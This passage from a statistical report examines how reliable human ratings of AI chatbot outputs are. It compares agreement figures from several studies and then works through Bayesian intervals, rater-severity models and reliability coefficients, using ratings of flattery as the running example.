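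In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, annotators rated the similarity of two AI replies from 1 to 5. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.61 for similarity of form, which includes visible features such as lists and headings, but 0.33 for similarity of meaning. Flattery has no answer key and no such visible markers, so agreement on it is probably closer to the lower figure.

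### A near-perfect result

Tiwari (2026) reports much higher agreement in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*. Nine people each scored 300 responses from 0 to 100 for overall quality. The correlation between two people's scores averaged 0.967, and no pair fell below 0.939. The reliability of the nine-person average was 0.996.

The table uses the Spearman–Brown formula to make all the results comparable, which removes part of the contrast with the other studies.

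| Study | One rating | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues, quality with the lowest ICC | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| Broukhim and colleagues, text | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| Jafari and colleagues, quality with the highest ICC | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| Broukhim and colleagues, audio | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| Tiwari | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The reliability of an average of nine ratings ranges from 0.46 to 1.00 across the studies, which makes them look more alike than they are. For single ratings, the error variance is about three times the true-score variance in the text study, but only about a thirtieth of it in Tiwari's study.

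The most obvious explanation, that Tiwari's responses differed more in quality, can explain only part of the gap. They came from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Such a model often fails completely and occasionally gets something right, whereas the models in PRISM could all hold a conversation. But even if Tiwari's responses had differed as much as the scale allows, with half of the scores at 0 and half at 100, the standard deviation would be 50, and a correlation of 0.967 would imply a standard error of only 50 × √0.033, or about 9 points. Typical errors in the text study must have been considerably larger, because people who preferred one of two replies rated them 42 points apart on average, and about three-quarters of the variance in ratings was error.

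Tiwari's annotators therefore also made smaller errors, and the tasks may explain why. Two of the five categories were mathematics and factual knowledge, where a response is usually right or wrong, and the other three were reasoning, instruction following and writing. A shared rubric with set scores for wrong answers could have reduced errors further. The language models that Tiwari compared with the annotators had a rubric with descriptions for each range of 20 points. But the psychiatrists also had a rubric, so a rubric alone doesn't produce agreement.

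Combining the categories may also have raised the correlation, as in the drug-discovery study. If everyone gave the mathematics responses very low scores and the writing responses middling ones, the scores would correlate even if people disagreed about which piece of writing was best. Tiwari doesn't report human agreement for each category.

The choice of raters could still explain the high correlation. Tiwari states that they worked independently but doesn't describe who they were or how they were trained. People who had practised together would share some of their errors, which would inflate the correlation. The correlation of 0.967 between different people is also higher than most of the results for people who rate the same output twice. It would be risky to conclude from this study that one rater is enough, especially for a quality like flattery.

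### The same rater again

Few studies of AI outputs have had people repeat their ratings. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* and the drug-discovery study included some repeats, as did two other studies. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared a personalised reply to one of their own questions with an ordinary reply. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), representatives of disability organisations rated how well AI-generated images portrayed their communities.

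| Study | What people repeated | Time between ratings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity* | 8 people, 3 pairs of replies each | At least 12 other pairs | Same rating 67 to 79% of the time, and never more than one point off |
| Granqvist and colleagues | 5 people, 5 answers each | Within the same set of 35 | Same label 82% of the time, weighted kappa 0.69 |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 10 people, 75 comparisons in total | Three days | Same preferred reply 68% of the time |
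| *Community Scorers* | 1 person, some of the images | Six months | Weighted kappa 0.54 |

Consistency seems to fall as the time between ratings grows, as it did in the studies of labelled texts in the section on retests. But the four studies here used different tasks and measures, so they can't show that time is the cause.

The samples are also very small. The finding that nobody's rating changed by more than one point is based on 24 repeated ratings for each kind of similarity. If larger changes occurred 10% of the time, a sample of 24 would still contain none about one time in 12. People also rated the repeated pairs within the same session, although the researchers swapped the two replies to make the pairs harder to recognise.

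In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people chose the same reply again in 51 of 75 repeated comparisons (68%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 57 to 79%). Those who had originally found one reply much better chose it again 74% of the time, compared with 59% for those who had found it only slightly better. The researchers therefore tested their models only on the strong preferences. The evidence that strong preferences are more stable is weak, although the idea is plausible. With 46 strong and 29 slight preferences, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −7 to 37 percentage points.

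The researchers started with 100 candidate pairs per person and kept the 15 whose replies differed most because of the personal information. People would probably be less consistent on ordinary pairs, whose replies differ less. But this is one of the few studies in which a retest is exactly the right test of reliability, because the participants were judging replies to their own questions and nobody else's opinion counted.

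The image study had one rater, who had spent months consulting a community before rating images on its behalf. Quadratic weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones, and it is close to an ordinary correlation when the average rating doesn't change. A value of 0.54 therefore suggests that nearly half of the variance in one round of ratings did not carry over to the next.

The researchers think the rater learned to notice subtler mistakes, such as a blindfold on a blind person or an incorrectly used cane, and they describe the changes as refinement rather than random noise. They base this on a handful of images whose ratings changed. But if the rater had become stricter overall, the second round of ratings should have been lower, and the researchers report that the two distributions were broadly similar. The rating for one of their own examples also rose. The rater may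 have refined some judgements and wavered on others.

Two of the studies measured both how consistent people were with themselves and how much they agreed with others. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, the same person's repeated ratings were always within one point of each other, while two people's ratings were that close only 78 to 84% of the time. This suggests that the annotators had lasting differences in what they considered similar, or that they remembered their first ratings.

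In the drug-discovery study, the weighted kappa, pooled over the four qualities, was 0.69 within raters and 0.59 between them. If kappa works roughly like a reliability coefficient here, raters' inconsistency with themselves accounts for 0.31 of the 0.41 shortfall from perfect agreement between raters, or about three-quarters. This share is very uncertain because the repeats covered only five questions. But it is close to the share implied by Abercrombie and colleagues' figures for labelled texts, and higher than in the flattery example, where momentary fluctuation makes up 0.60 of the 1.40 in error variance, or about 43%.

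### Does a longer scale help?

On a seven-point scale, a rater who would like to give 4.4 has to choose 4. This rounding adds an error with a variance of about the square of the step width divided by 12, or 0.08 for one-point steps. Removing this error from the flattery ratings would lower their total variance from 2.00 to 1.92 and raise their reliability only from 0.30 to 0.31. A scale from 1 to 100 would therefore help little unless it also changed how carefully people rate.

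Very short scales lower reliability more. If the team offered only three options (1, 4 and 7), the steps would be three points wide and the rounding error would have a variance of 0.75. Reliability would fall to 0.60/2.67, or 0.22.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, cite earlier research that fits this calculation, in which fine-grained scales tended to give more consistent human ratings of computer-generated language than coarse or yes-or-no ones. In the paper's own experiment, 12 graduate students rated 150 outputs and other texts on three scales (0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100), with each student using the scales in a random order. The texts came from six benchmarks on varied subjects, including toxicity and the quality of summaries. Six language models rated the same texts.

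The students' average ratings were highly reliable on all three scales. This is weaker evidence that a single rating is reliable, because averaging over 12 people removes most of the error. A single rating has a reliability of 0.61 if the average of 12 has a reliability of 0.95, and 0.89 if the average reaches 0.99. The choice of scale could therefore make a large difference to the reliability of a single rating while hardly changing that of the average.

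The students and the language models agreed most on the scale from 0 to 5, less on the scale from 0 to 100, and least on the scale from 0 to 10. This doesn't mean that people rate more reliably on a short scale, because agreement didn't fall steadily as the scales got longer. The students could also use fractions on all three scales, so a student who wanted to give 7 out of 10 could give 3.5 out of 5. Li and colleagues suggest that the range of numbers affects how raters calibrate their scores. For example, a person and a language model may mean different things by 7 out of 10 even if they agree about the output.

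The studies of AI outputs also give little reason to expect that a scale with more points would make ratings much more reliable. Tiwari's annotators and the readers in the text study both used scales of about 100 points, but the reliability of a single rating was 0.97 for the annotators and 0.24 for the readers. The psychiatrists used a five-point scale, and on the quality they rated most reliably, their ratings were about as reliable as the readers'.

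### Do people always have an opinion to report?

So far, this report has treated every rating as a lasting opinion plus error. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some ratings have no lasting opinion behind them. They draw on Philip Converse's 1964 study of American voters. On several political issues, voters' answers to the same question at different times were only weakly correlated, which suggested that many voters had no settled view and answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

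Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. Someone with a constructed preference has reasons for the rating, but might think of different reasons the next day. Other inconsistent ratings are measurement artefacts, which arise when someone misreads the output or misunderstands the task.

Ghafouri and colleagues also draw evidence from PRISM, where some participants happened to rate the same reply to the same prompt more than once. One person asked a chatbot whether Kanye West was a good role model and rated its noncommittal answer 87 one time and 54 another. Ghafouri and colleagues consider this a constructed preference, since the answer could seem either balanced or evasive. Another person rated "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100. They classify this as a non-attitude because they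 can't think of any preference that would produce such different ratings of a greeting.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in this way and counted 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artefacts and 1 as a real but unsettled opinion. They acknowledge that they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are from these cases, because they included only those in which the two ratings differed by at least 15 points.

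They also argue that a difference of 15 points is more than ordinary noise, because it is about one standard deviation of the changes in people's scores. But on a bell curve, about a third of all changes are larger than one standard deviation. If a single rating has a standard error of 15 points, error alone will make nearly half of all repeated ratings differ by 15 points or more.

Estimating how common such differences are requires counting all repeated ratings, including the consistent ones. Ghafouri and colleagues report that 136 of 683 pairs of ratings (20%) were inconsistent. However, only 65 of those 136 pairs involved identical replies, so many of the differences may reflect one reply being better than the other. In a later check with the same similarity threshold, they found that 55% of 43,933 pairs were inconsistent. They measured similarity between prompts, so this larger set probably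 includes many different replies to the same prompt, which people have good reason to rate differently.

Another weakness of the classification is that Ghafouri and colleagues identified non-attitudes largely by asking whether the content gave people any plausible basis for a preference. Their finding that all 18 inconsistent ratings of greetings, thanks and similar exchanges were non-attitudes therefore follows almost directly from how they defined the category. People may instead have been sure that a greeting was fine but unsure whether "fine" meant 50, because it was nothing special, or 100, because nothing was wrong with it. They also rated the greetings during live conversations, so the rest of the conversation may have influenced their ratings.

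A second dataset, PluriHarms, provides better evidence because it includes people who answered consistently. In it, 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer different requests, on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent except in wording. A person's two ratings of a pair differed by at most 15 points in 71% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%.

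One of the pairs asked how to find weaknesses in an app. 63% of people rated the two requests within 15 points of each other, while 22% rated them more than 30 points apart. If everyone made errors of the same typical size and the differences followed a bell curve, only about 7% would be more than 30 points apart. Most people were therefore fairly consistent, but a minority changed their ratings drastically. Those people may have had no settled opinion, or they may have seen a real difference between the requests. One request asked for "detailed steps" and the other specified that nobody would exploit the weaknesses, so it is debatable whether the two are equivalent.

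Ghafouri and colleagues also claim that inconsistent raters are more lenient. When they split the PluriHarms raters at the median, the less consistent half rated harm 13 points lower on average. But they measure inconsistency by how much a person's ratings vary among different requests on the same theme, relative to that person's ratings in general. Someone who carefully separates mild requests from serious ones would also count as inconsistent. So the result is weak evidence about non-attitudes, although it does show that dropping these raters would change the averages.

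Inattention is a simpler explanation for many of these results. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, but people who notice an obviously nonsensical reply can still rate a greeting carelessly. They also concede that a non-attitude and a very unstable preference can produce identical ratings. More repetitions would show how much a person's ratings vary, but not whether the person had an opinion.

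For an evaluator who averages several people's ratings, this distinction often matters less than whether the errors are independent. Averaging doesn't help if everyone reacts to the same superficial feature. Another pair of requests in PluriHarms asked how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. The average harm rating was 80 for one wording and 65 for the other, and adding more raters would only make the estimate of that difference more precise. If the two requests are equivalent, that difference is a greater problem for evaluators than the person who rated them 100 and 0.

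Non-attitudes matter more when an evaluator wants each person's own view, for example to adapt a chatbot to individual users. A person who rates the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 still has a true score in the statistical sense, but that score might not reflect any opinion the person holds. A chatbot trained to match it would then be fitting noise.

### Why the figures can't be averaged

Apart from Tiwari's, these studies suggest that one person's rating is a poor guide to how someone else would rate the same output, at least for qualities without an answer key. The figures measure different things, so they can't be summarised as a single typical reliability. An ICC(2,1) counts differences in raters' severity as error, while the correlations in Tiwari's study ignore them. Percentage agreement depends on how many options raters have, and the retests cover gaps from a few minutes to six months.

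Evaluators can correct for some of these differences, for instance by converting the reliability of an average into that of one rating. But they can't correct for the choice of outputs unless the researchers report how much the true scores varied. That choice can raise or lower the reliability figures. Jafari and colleagues wrote their prompts to cover difficult and dangerous situations, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept the pairs with the clearest differences, and Ghafouri and colleagues classified only ratings that had already changed.

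An average would also lead to bad decisions. The mean of 0.24 from the text study and 0.97 from Tiwari's is about 0.60. A team that relied on it would recruit three raters per output and expect their mean rating to have a reliability of 0.82. If its raters behaved like the readers in the text study, the actual reliability would be 0.49.

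## What does the width of a Bayesian interval measure?

Because published reliabilities transfer poorly from one study to another, a team may prefer to estimate how uncertain its own scores are. Bayesian statistics does this by representing what someone knows about an unknown quantity as a set of probabilities and updating them as data come in. *LLM judges on trial*, from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends this approach for AI evaluations, partly because it avoids committing to a single estimate when data are noisy or scarce.

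Suppose for simplicity that a reply's true flattery score can only be 3, 4 or 5. Experience with similar replies suggests probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%, which are the prior. One rater then gives the reply a 6. The likelihood is the probability that a rater would give a 6 for each possible true score. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, then rescaling the products to add up to 1, gives the posterior.

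| True score | Prior | Likelihood of a 6 | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.048 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.048 | 0.48 |

A rating of 6 is three times as likely for a reply with a true score of 5 as for one with a true score of 4. But replies with a true score of 4 are three times as common, so a reply rated 6 is equally likely to have either true score.

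When true scores can take any value, the posterior is a curve, and a 95% credible interval is a range that has a 95% probability of containing the true score, given the model, the prior and the data. The confidence intervals in earlier sections are instead defined to have 95% coverage, meaning that 95% of the intervals would contain the true value if researchers repeated the study many times. A 95% credible interval has that coverage only if the model and the prior are about right.

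### A model of the flattery ratings

In a hierarchical model, the prior for one output comes from the other outputs. A simple version for the flattery ratings is:

rating = overall average + output effect + rater effect + remaining error

The output effects and the rater effects each follow a bell curve with its own variance, which the model estimates from all the ratings. These variances are the variance components of generalisability theory, but the model also gives a posterior for each output and rater.

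If the team already knows the variances, the posterior for an output is a bell curve too, and its variance has a simple formula. Let V be the variance of true scores and E the error variance divided by the number of raters. The reciprocals of the variances add up:

1/posterior variance = 1/V + 1/E

which is the same as

posterior variance = V × E/(V + E)

In the running example V is 0.60, and if each output has its own raters, E is 1.40 for a single rating. The posterior variance is 0.84/2.00 = 0.42 and the standard deviation is 0.65. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations to either side, so it is 2.54 points wide. With nine raters, E falls to 0.156, the posterior variance to 0.124 and the width to 1.38 points. The interval is 3.04 points wide before anyone has rated the output, so the first rating narrows it by only half a point.

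The model also moves the estimate towards the average (shrinkage). If outputs average 4 and a single rater gives one output a 6, the interval for that output is centred on 4.6 and runs from 3.3 to 5.9. If nine raters give it an average of 6, the interval runs from 4.9 to 6.3.

The table shows how the width changes with the prior, the spread of true scores and the size of the errors.

| | One rater | Nine raters |
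|---|---|---|
| Running example | 2.54 | 1.38 |
| Flat prior, which ignores the other outputs | 4.64 | 1.55 |
| Outputs from one restrained chatbot (V = 0.10) | 1.20 | 0.97 |
| Grovelling and curt replies mixed (V = 3.00) | 3.83 | 1.51 |
| Error variance half as large | 2.23 | 1.03 |

The prior affects the interval a lot when there is one rater, but only a little when there are nine. The interval is also narrower when true scores vary less, as they do for the restrained chatbot, even though a single rating of that chatbot has a reliability of only 0.07.

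The formula for the width doesn't include the ratings themselves. Nine raters who all choose 4 produce the same width as nine who split between 2 and 6, because the team fixed the error variance in advance. In practice, the team has to estimate the variances, and with one rating per output it can estimate only their total, 2.00. With a prior that attributed 1.90 of this total to the outputs and 0.10 to error, the same ratings would give a width of 1.21 points instead of 2.54.

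### Thresholds on a hidden scale

The model so far treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 6 to 7, but raters may not use the scale that way. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a ten-point rubric on which moving from 5 to 6 might cross a fundamental threshold, while moving from 9 to 10 might reflect a small improvement to an already good answer.

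They therefore use an ordered logistic model, which assumes that a rater forms a judgement on a hidden continuous scale. Thresholds cut this scale into the available scores, so a seven-point question has six of them. A judgement below the first threshold becomes a 1, one between the first and second becomes a 2, and so on. The judgement varies randomly around the output's position, which gives each score a probability:

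probability of score j or lower = 1/(1 + e^(position − threshold j))

The model estimates the thresholds from how often raters use each score. Suppose they lie at −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 4.0, with the last one so high because raters are reluctant to give a 7. Moving a reply from position 0 to position 1 then raises its average rating by 0.82 points, while moving it from 3 to 4 raises it by only 0.41, even though perceived flattery increases by the same amount. Katoch, Selby and colleagues also allow unequally spaced thresholds in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026). They cite work by the psychologists Torrin Liddell and John Kruschke showing that treating ordered categories as evenly spaced numbers can distort estimated effects or even reverse them.

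However, the hidden scale has arbitrary units, so a width on it can't be compared with 2.54 points. Dubois and colleagues suggest simulating ratings from the fitted model to translate an effect back into scores. This translation can change which outputs look uncertain. If all nine raters give a reply a 7, its hidden position could be almost anywhere far above the top threshold, so its interval on the hidden scale is wide. But its average rating must be close to 7, so its interval in points is narrow.

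### Rater severity

Many-facet Rasch models, which come from educational testing, combine thresholds with rater severity. With only one question, the version in *Rating the Raters* reduces to:

log odds of score k rather than k − 1 = output's position − rater's severity − threshold k

A rater's odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring scores fall by a factor of 2.7 for each additional unit of severity. The model can estimate severity if raters score some of the same outputs. In the running example, if the same nine people rated a large set of outputs, the error variance of one rating would fall from 1.40 to 1.10, which is the part that affects ranking. The nine-rater interval for an output's position relative to the others would narrow from 1.38 to 1.25 points.

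The estimated thresholds can also show problems with the answer options. *Rating the Raters* applied such a model to nine language models that rated social-media comments for hate speech. On the question about violence, the models agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.758), but the thresholds were out of order. This means at least one answer option was not the most likely choice at any position on the scale. The ordered logistic model can't reveal this problem because it forces the thresholds to be in order.

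Raters may differ in more than severity. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) predicts human verdicts from automatic uncertainty scores and gives each rater an offset and a slope, so raters can differ both in how readily they say yes and in how closely their verdicts follow the score.

### What can an interval describe?

The same ratings can give a narrow interval for one quantity and a wide interval for another. The table extends the running example, with flat priors for chatbots' averages and the assumption that one chatbot's replies vary as much as outputs in general.

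| Quantity | Data | Width of 95% interval | How to narrow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply's score | One rating | 2.54 points | More raters for that reply |
| A chatbot's average score | 100 replies, each with its own rater | 0.55 points | More replies |
| Difference between two chatbots' averages | 100 such replies from each | 0.78 points | More replies, or the same raters for both chatbots |
| A rater's severity | 20 replies rated by that person | 1.01 points | More ratings by that person |
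| Reliability of a single rating | 100 replies with two raters each | 0.36, on a scale from 0 to 1 | More replies with repeated ratings |

The chatbot's average is the easiest of these to estimate. The variance of the estimate is the total variance divided by the number of replies, 2.00/100, so the team doesn't have to know how much of the 2.00 is error. With one rating per reply, the team can therefore estimate the average to within about a quarter of a point, though each reply's score remains very uncertain.

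This interval is for the average over all the replies the chatbot might give. If the team cares only about these 100 replies, differences between them no longer add uncertainty, and the width falls to 0.46. Published intervals are often this narrower kind. For example, *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the prompts in a benchmark as fixed and leaves generalising beyond them to future work.

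They also show that an interval for an average can't replace an interval for a different summary. They ran a web-search agent repeatedly on 27 questions. A single run passed 17 of them, but the most probable number of questions with a true pass rate above 90% was 6.

When comparing two models, the relevant interval is the one around the difference between their averages. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar et al., 2025) recommends not declaring a winner when the two models' intervals overlap. In the example, the two 95% intervals overlap until the averages are 0.55 points apart, but a gap of 0.39 is enough for the 95% interval of the difference to exclude zero. By the paper's formula for confidence in a ranking, a gap of 0.55 corresponds to 99.7%. An evaluator who can't collect many ratings would discard useful information by waiting for that much confidence.

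The width of an interval for a reliability coefficient shows how precisely the team knows the coefficient, not how high it is, so a reliability of 0.10 can have a very narrow interval. Mignemi and Manolopoulou (2024), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Models for Multiple Raters*, point out that the intraclass correlation may differ between subgroups of raters, in which case a single interval for all raters would hide the difference.

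Dubois and colleagues compute such an interval for Krippendorff's alpha by simulating ratings from their fitted model. In their invented data, alpha was below zero. It became much higher when they removed each rater's severity from the simulated ratings, which shows that the raters differed mostly in strictness. This supports the explanation suggested earlier for the negative alpha among the three psychiatrists. The interval also became wider, so the higher estimate of agreement was less certain.

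### Collecting data until the interval is narrow

Several recent evaluation methods use posterior uncertainty to decide how much data to collect. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a program, optstop, that monitors the credible interval during an evaluation and stops collecting data when the interval is narrower than a chosen limit. It applies one limit to repeated answers to the same prompt and another to a model's overall performance on a task.

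Pilditch tested the program in nine settings, combining three types of score with three levels of performance. Each setting had about 200 prompts, with ten answers per prompt. Pilditch ran every evaluation to the end and compared the full result with the result at the point where the program would have stopped. Stopping early would have required 57% to 97% fewer answers, and the scores differed by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reduction was largest when performance was close to the top or bottom of the scale, where answers vary less.

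The program guards against intervals that are narrow by chance. If a model appears to succeed less than 1% of the time, the program multiplies the width by five before comparing it with the limit, so it keeps collecting data for longer and is more likely to observe a rare success. For ratings in ordered categories, the program estimates the most common score. A few ratings that happen to agree could make that estimate look certain, so the program also checks that the whole distribution of scores is concentrated. A second rule ends data collection when the width has stopped shrinking much, so an evaluation can stop while the interval is still wide.

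Pilditch claims only limited accuracy for the method and calls the limit a "precision target rather than an accuracy guarantee". In a simulation with right-or-wrong answers, 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. If the errors follow a bell curve and the intervals are otherwise sound, the intervals would have to be almost 50% wider to reach 94%. Kher and colleagues found the opposite problem in a study with ordinal scores, where their 90% intervals contained the true value in 98 to 100% of runs. An interval's stated probability is therefore worth checking by simulation before a team bases decisions on the width.

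The close match between early and full results doesn't show that the scores are right either, because both come from the same data and a biased judge would affect them equally. Katoch and colleagues make this point about language models as judges, noting that more comparisons narrow the interval around a biased estimate without correcting the bias.

Kher and colleagues use the posterior to pick the prompt whose next answer should most reduce the variance of the final summary. Their method needed 43 to 44% fewer answers than equal sampling on two tests of AI agents, but saved almost none on a set of harmful requests, because the model refused nearly all of them.

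In these studies, a new observation is usually a new answer from the model, not another person's rating of the same answer. Kher and colleagues note that if the judge is also inconsistent, their estimates describe the model and the judge together, and they don't separate the two. So a narrow interval from such a method isn't evidence that people would agree about an output.

The limits also don't carry over easily to human ratings. Pilditch's limit of 0.05 corresponds to 0.30 points on a scale from 1 to 7. To get a 97% interval that narrow for one reply's flattery, the team would need about 290 raters for that reply. For a chatbot's average, about 420 replies with one rating each would be enough. If the team treats the error variance as known, it has no reason to monitor the width, because it can calculate the required number of raters in advance. A stopping rule can save ratings only if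 some outputs turn out to be easier to rate than others.

The prior also affects when such a rule stops. Hariri and colleagues suggest adding trials until intervals reach a width set in advance, and their default prior amounts to one imaginary observation of each possible score, or seven imaginary ratings on a seven-point scale. Applied to one real rating of 6, their formula gives an interval about 2.6 points wide, which is close to the 2.54 in the running example, but only by coincidence. A single rating contains no information about how much raters differ, so the formula would give the same width even if everyone agreed on the 6.

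### Can other data reveal the uncertainty of a single rating?

*A Bayesian Approach to Quantify the Uncertainty of Human Ratings* (ICML 2026) proposes a way to estimate the uncertainty of individual ratings without repeating them. The method pairs each rating with objective data about the same case. One hidden variable represents what the rating and the objective data have in common, and another represents fluctuations in the human judgement. The prior for the second variable depends on the data, so the model can treat some ratings as more uncertain than others. Neural networks approximate the posterior, which makes the method practical for large datasets.

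For flattery, the objective data might include the number of compliments in a reply or how often the chatbot agrees with the user. Like the correction for attenuation, the approach relies on what a rating shares with another measure, so the objective data must capture the quality being rated. If they reflected only 0.40 of the 0.60 in true variance between outputs, the team could mistake the remaining 0.20 for error and estimate the error variance at 1.60 instead of 1.40.

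The model can also make the reverse mistake and count a rater's personal reaction as content. If one person rates every reply and finds exclamation marks more flattering than other raters would, the model could explain that reaction using punctuation in the objective data. The model also has to assume that the data can predict which ratings are uncertain, because the error in a rating can't be estimated from that rating alone.

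The developers report that the model accurately recovered the uncertainty in synthetic data, where they knew the correct answer. They also applied it to brain scans paired with behavioural tests for autism, but not to ratings of AI outputs. A team that wanted to use it on ratings of flattery could have several people rate a random sample of the replies and check whether their ratings differ more on the replies that the model marks as uncertain.

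## How can posterior variance be turned into a reliability coefficient?

The posterior variance of a score becomes a reliability coefficient once the team compares it with the variance of the true scores:

reliability = 1 − average posterior variance / true-score variance

In the flattery example the true-score variance is 0.60. With one rater per output the posterior variance is 0.42, so reliability is 1 − 0.42/0.60 = 0.30. With nine raters the posterior variance is 0.124, so reliability is 1 − 0.124/0.60 = 0.79. Generalisability theory gave the same two values for these designs.

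The posterior variance is V × E/(V + E), where V is the true-score variance and E is the error variance of an output's average rating. Dividing it by V leaves E/(V + E), the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from error. Subtracting that share from 1 gives V/(V + E), which is the definition of reliability.

### What the division does

Before anyone rates an output, the variance of its true score under the model is the variance of true scores across outputs, 0.60. One rating reduces it to 0.42. The reliability coefficient is the share of the initial variance that the rating removes, 0.18/0.60, or 30%.

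The team can do the same calculation with squared interval widths. The 95% interval is 3.04 points wide before the rating and 2.54 points wide after it, so the reliability is 1 − (2.54/3.04)² = 0.30. The team can't calculate reliability from the 2.54 alone, because it could be a large or a small improvement on what they already knew. For the restrained chatbot, the interval is 1.20 points wide after one rating, but it would have been 1.24 points wide without any, so the reliability is only 0.07.

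*The reliability of multilevel parameters in Bayesian regressions* (Arslan, 2024) uses a simulated diary study to show how much the division can matter within a single model. In the simulation, 300 people report on themselves for about 14 days each. The model estimates each person's average level, how much they vary from day to day, and how strongly they respond to a daily event.

| What the model estimates for each person | True-score variance | Average posterior variance | Reliability |
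|---|---|---|---|
| Average level | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Day-to-day variability | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| Response to the event | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

The variances are rounded, so they don't reproduce the last column exactly. People's responses to the event have a much smaller posterior variance than their average levels do, but they also have the lowest reliability, because people hardly differ in how they respond. Similarly, a set of ratings might be large enough to rank chatbots by how much they flatter on average, but far too small to rank them by how much more they flatter when users share their own work.

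Arslan also warns against calculating the true-score variance by squaring the average standard deviation, which is what Bayesian software usually reports. This gives too low a variance, so the values have to be squared before they are averaged. If the standard deviation is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.0, the square of the average is 0.56, but the average of the squares is 0.625.

The formula divides by the variation in true scores, so it applies to a set of outputs. *On the Information Obtainable from Comparative Judgments* defines reliability as the squared correlation between posterior means and true values, and notes that individual values therefore have no reliability coefficient. A team can report a credible interval for one reply, but the reliability of 0.30 describes ratings of the whole set.

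### Kelley's formula

Psychologists could do this calculation long before they had Bayesian software. In 1923 Truman Kelley published a formula for estimating a true score:

estimated true score = reliability × observed score + (1 − reliability) × group average

For a reply rated 6 in a collection that averages 4, the estimate is 0.30 × 6 + 0.70 × 4 = 4.6. This is also the centre of the interval from the hierarchical model in the previous section, because Kelley's formula applies the same shrinkage. According to Arslan, the psychometrician Melvin Novick connected the formula to Bayesian statistics in 1971.

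The estimate has its own standard error:

standard error of the estimate = standard deviation of observed scores × √(reliability × (1 − reliability))

The posterior standard deviation here is 1.41 × √0.21 = 0.65 points. It is smaller than the standard error of measurement, 1.18 points, because it describes the uncertainty in the shrunken estimate of 4.6, not in the raw rating of 6.

Arslan derives the conversion formula from this in three steps. Squaring the standard error gives observed variance × reliability × (1 − reliability). By the definition of reliability, the observed variance is the true-score variance divided by reliability, so the squared standard error equals true-score variance × (1 − reliability). Solving for reliability gives 1 − squared standard error / true-score variance. After first publishing this, Arslan came across a 2003 reference for the approach, and Jana Holtmann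 pointed him to related work from 2005.

### Matching the error to the right variance

Item response theory, the branch of psychometrics that the Rasch models belong to, calls the posterior mean an expected a posteriori (EAP) score. In the flattery example, an EAP score is the overall average plus 0.30 times the rating's distance from it. EAP scores therefore have a variance of 0.30² × 2.00 = 0.18, much less than the ratings themselves. The missing part of the true-score variance is the posterior variance:

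true-score variance (0.60) = variance of EAP scores (0.18) + average posterior variance (0.42)

The coefficient can therefore also be written as 0.18/(0.18 + 0.42) = 0.30, which psychometricians call empirical reliability. In an online exchange about the two versions, Bignardi (2025) expected them to agree given enough draws from the posterior. They can still differ somewhat when there are few outputs, because the model estimates the true-score variance for outputs in general, while empirical reliability uses only the outputs in the study.

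The formulas for turning posterior variance into a reliability coefficient look similar, so it's easy to divide by the wrong variance. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) is about comparative judgement, in which judges repeatedly choose the better of two pieces of work. It proposes posterior separation reliability, which divides the posterior variance by the variance of the posterior means. The table compares this coefficient with two calculations that give the usual reliability.

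| Error variance | Divided by | 1 − ratio, one rater | 1 − ratio, nine raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the raw averages | Variance of the raw averages | 1 − 1.40/2.00 = 0.30 | 1 − 0.156/0.756 = 0.79 |
| Posterior variance | True-score variance | 1 − 0.42/0.60 = 0.30 | 1 − 0.124/0.60 = 0.79 |
| Posterior variance | Variance of EAP scores | 1 − 0.42/0.18 = −1.33 | 1 − 0.124/0.476 = 0.74 |

Posterior separation reliability (the bottom row) is a sound index of how far apart the scores are, and its developers state that it has no lower limit. But a value of zero corresponds to an ordinary reliability of 0.50, so readers who apply the usual cutoffs to it will judge the scores too harshly. When the conversion formula holds, they can recover the ordinary reliability as 1/(2 − posterior separation reliability).

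### Explaining ratings or predicting true scores

Strictly speaking, the conversion formula and the classical definition of reliability answer different questions. Liu, Pek and Maydeu-Olivares (2024), in *Understanding Measurement Precision from a Regression Perspective*, treat both as results of a regression, but with the roles reversed. Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that true scores explain. The proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) is the share of the variance in true scores, or in positions on a hidden scale, that the data can predict. Their companion paper, *On a General Theoretical Framework of Reliability* (2024), puts the two formulas in the same form, which in the terms of the flattery example is:

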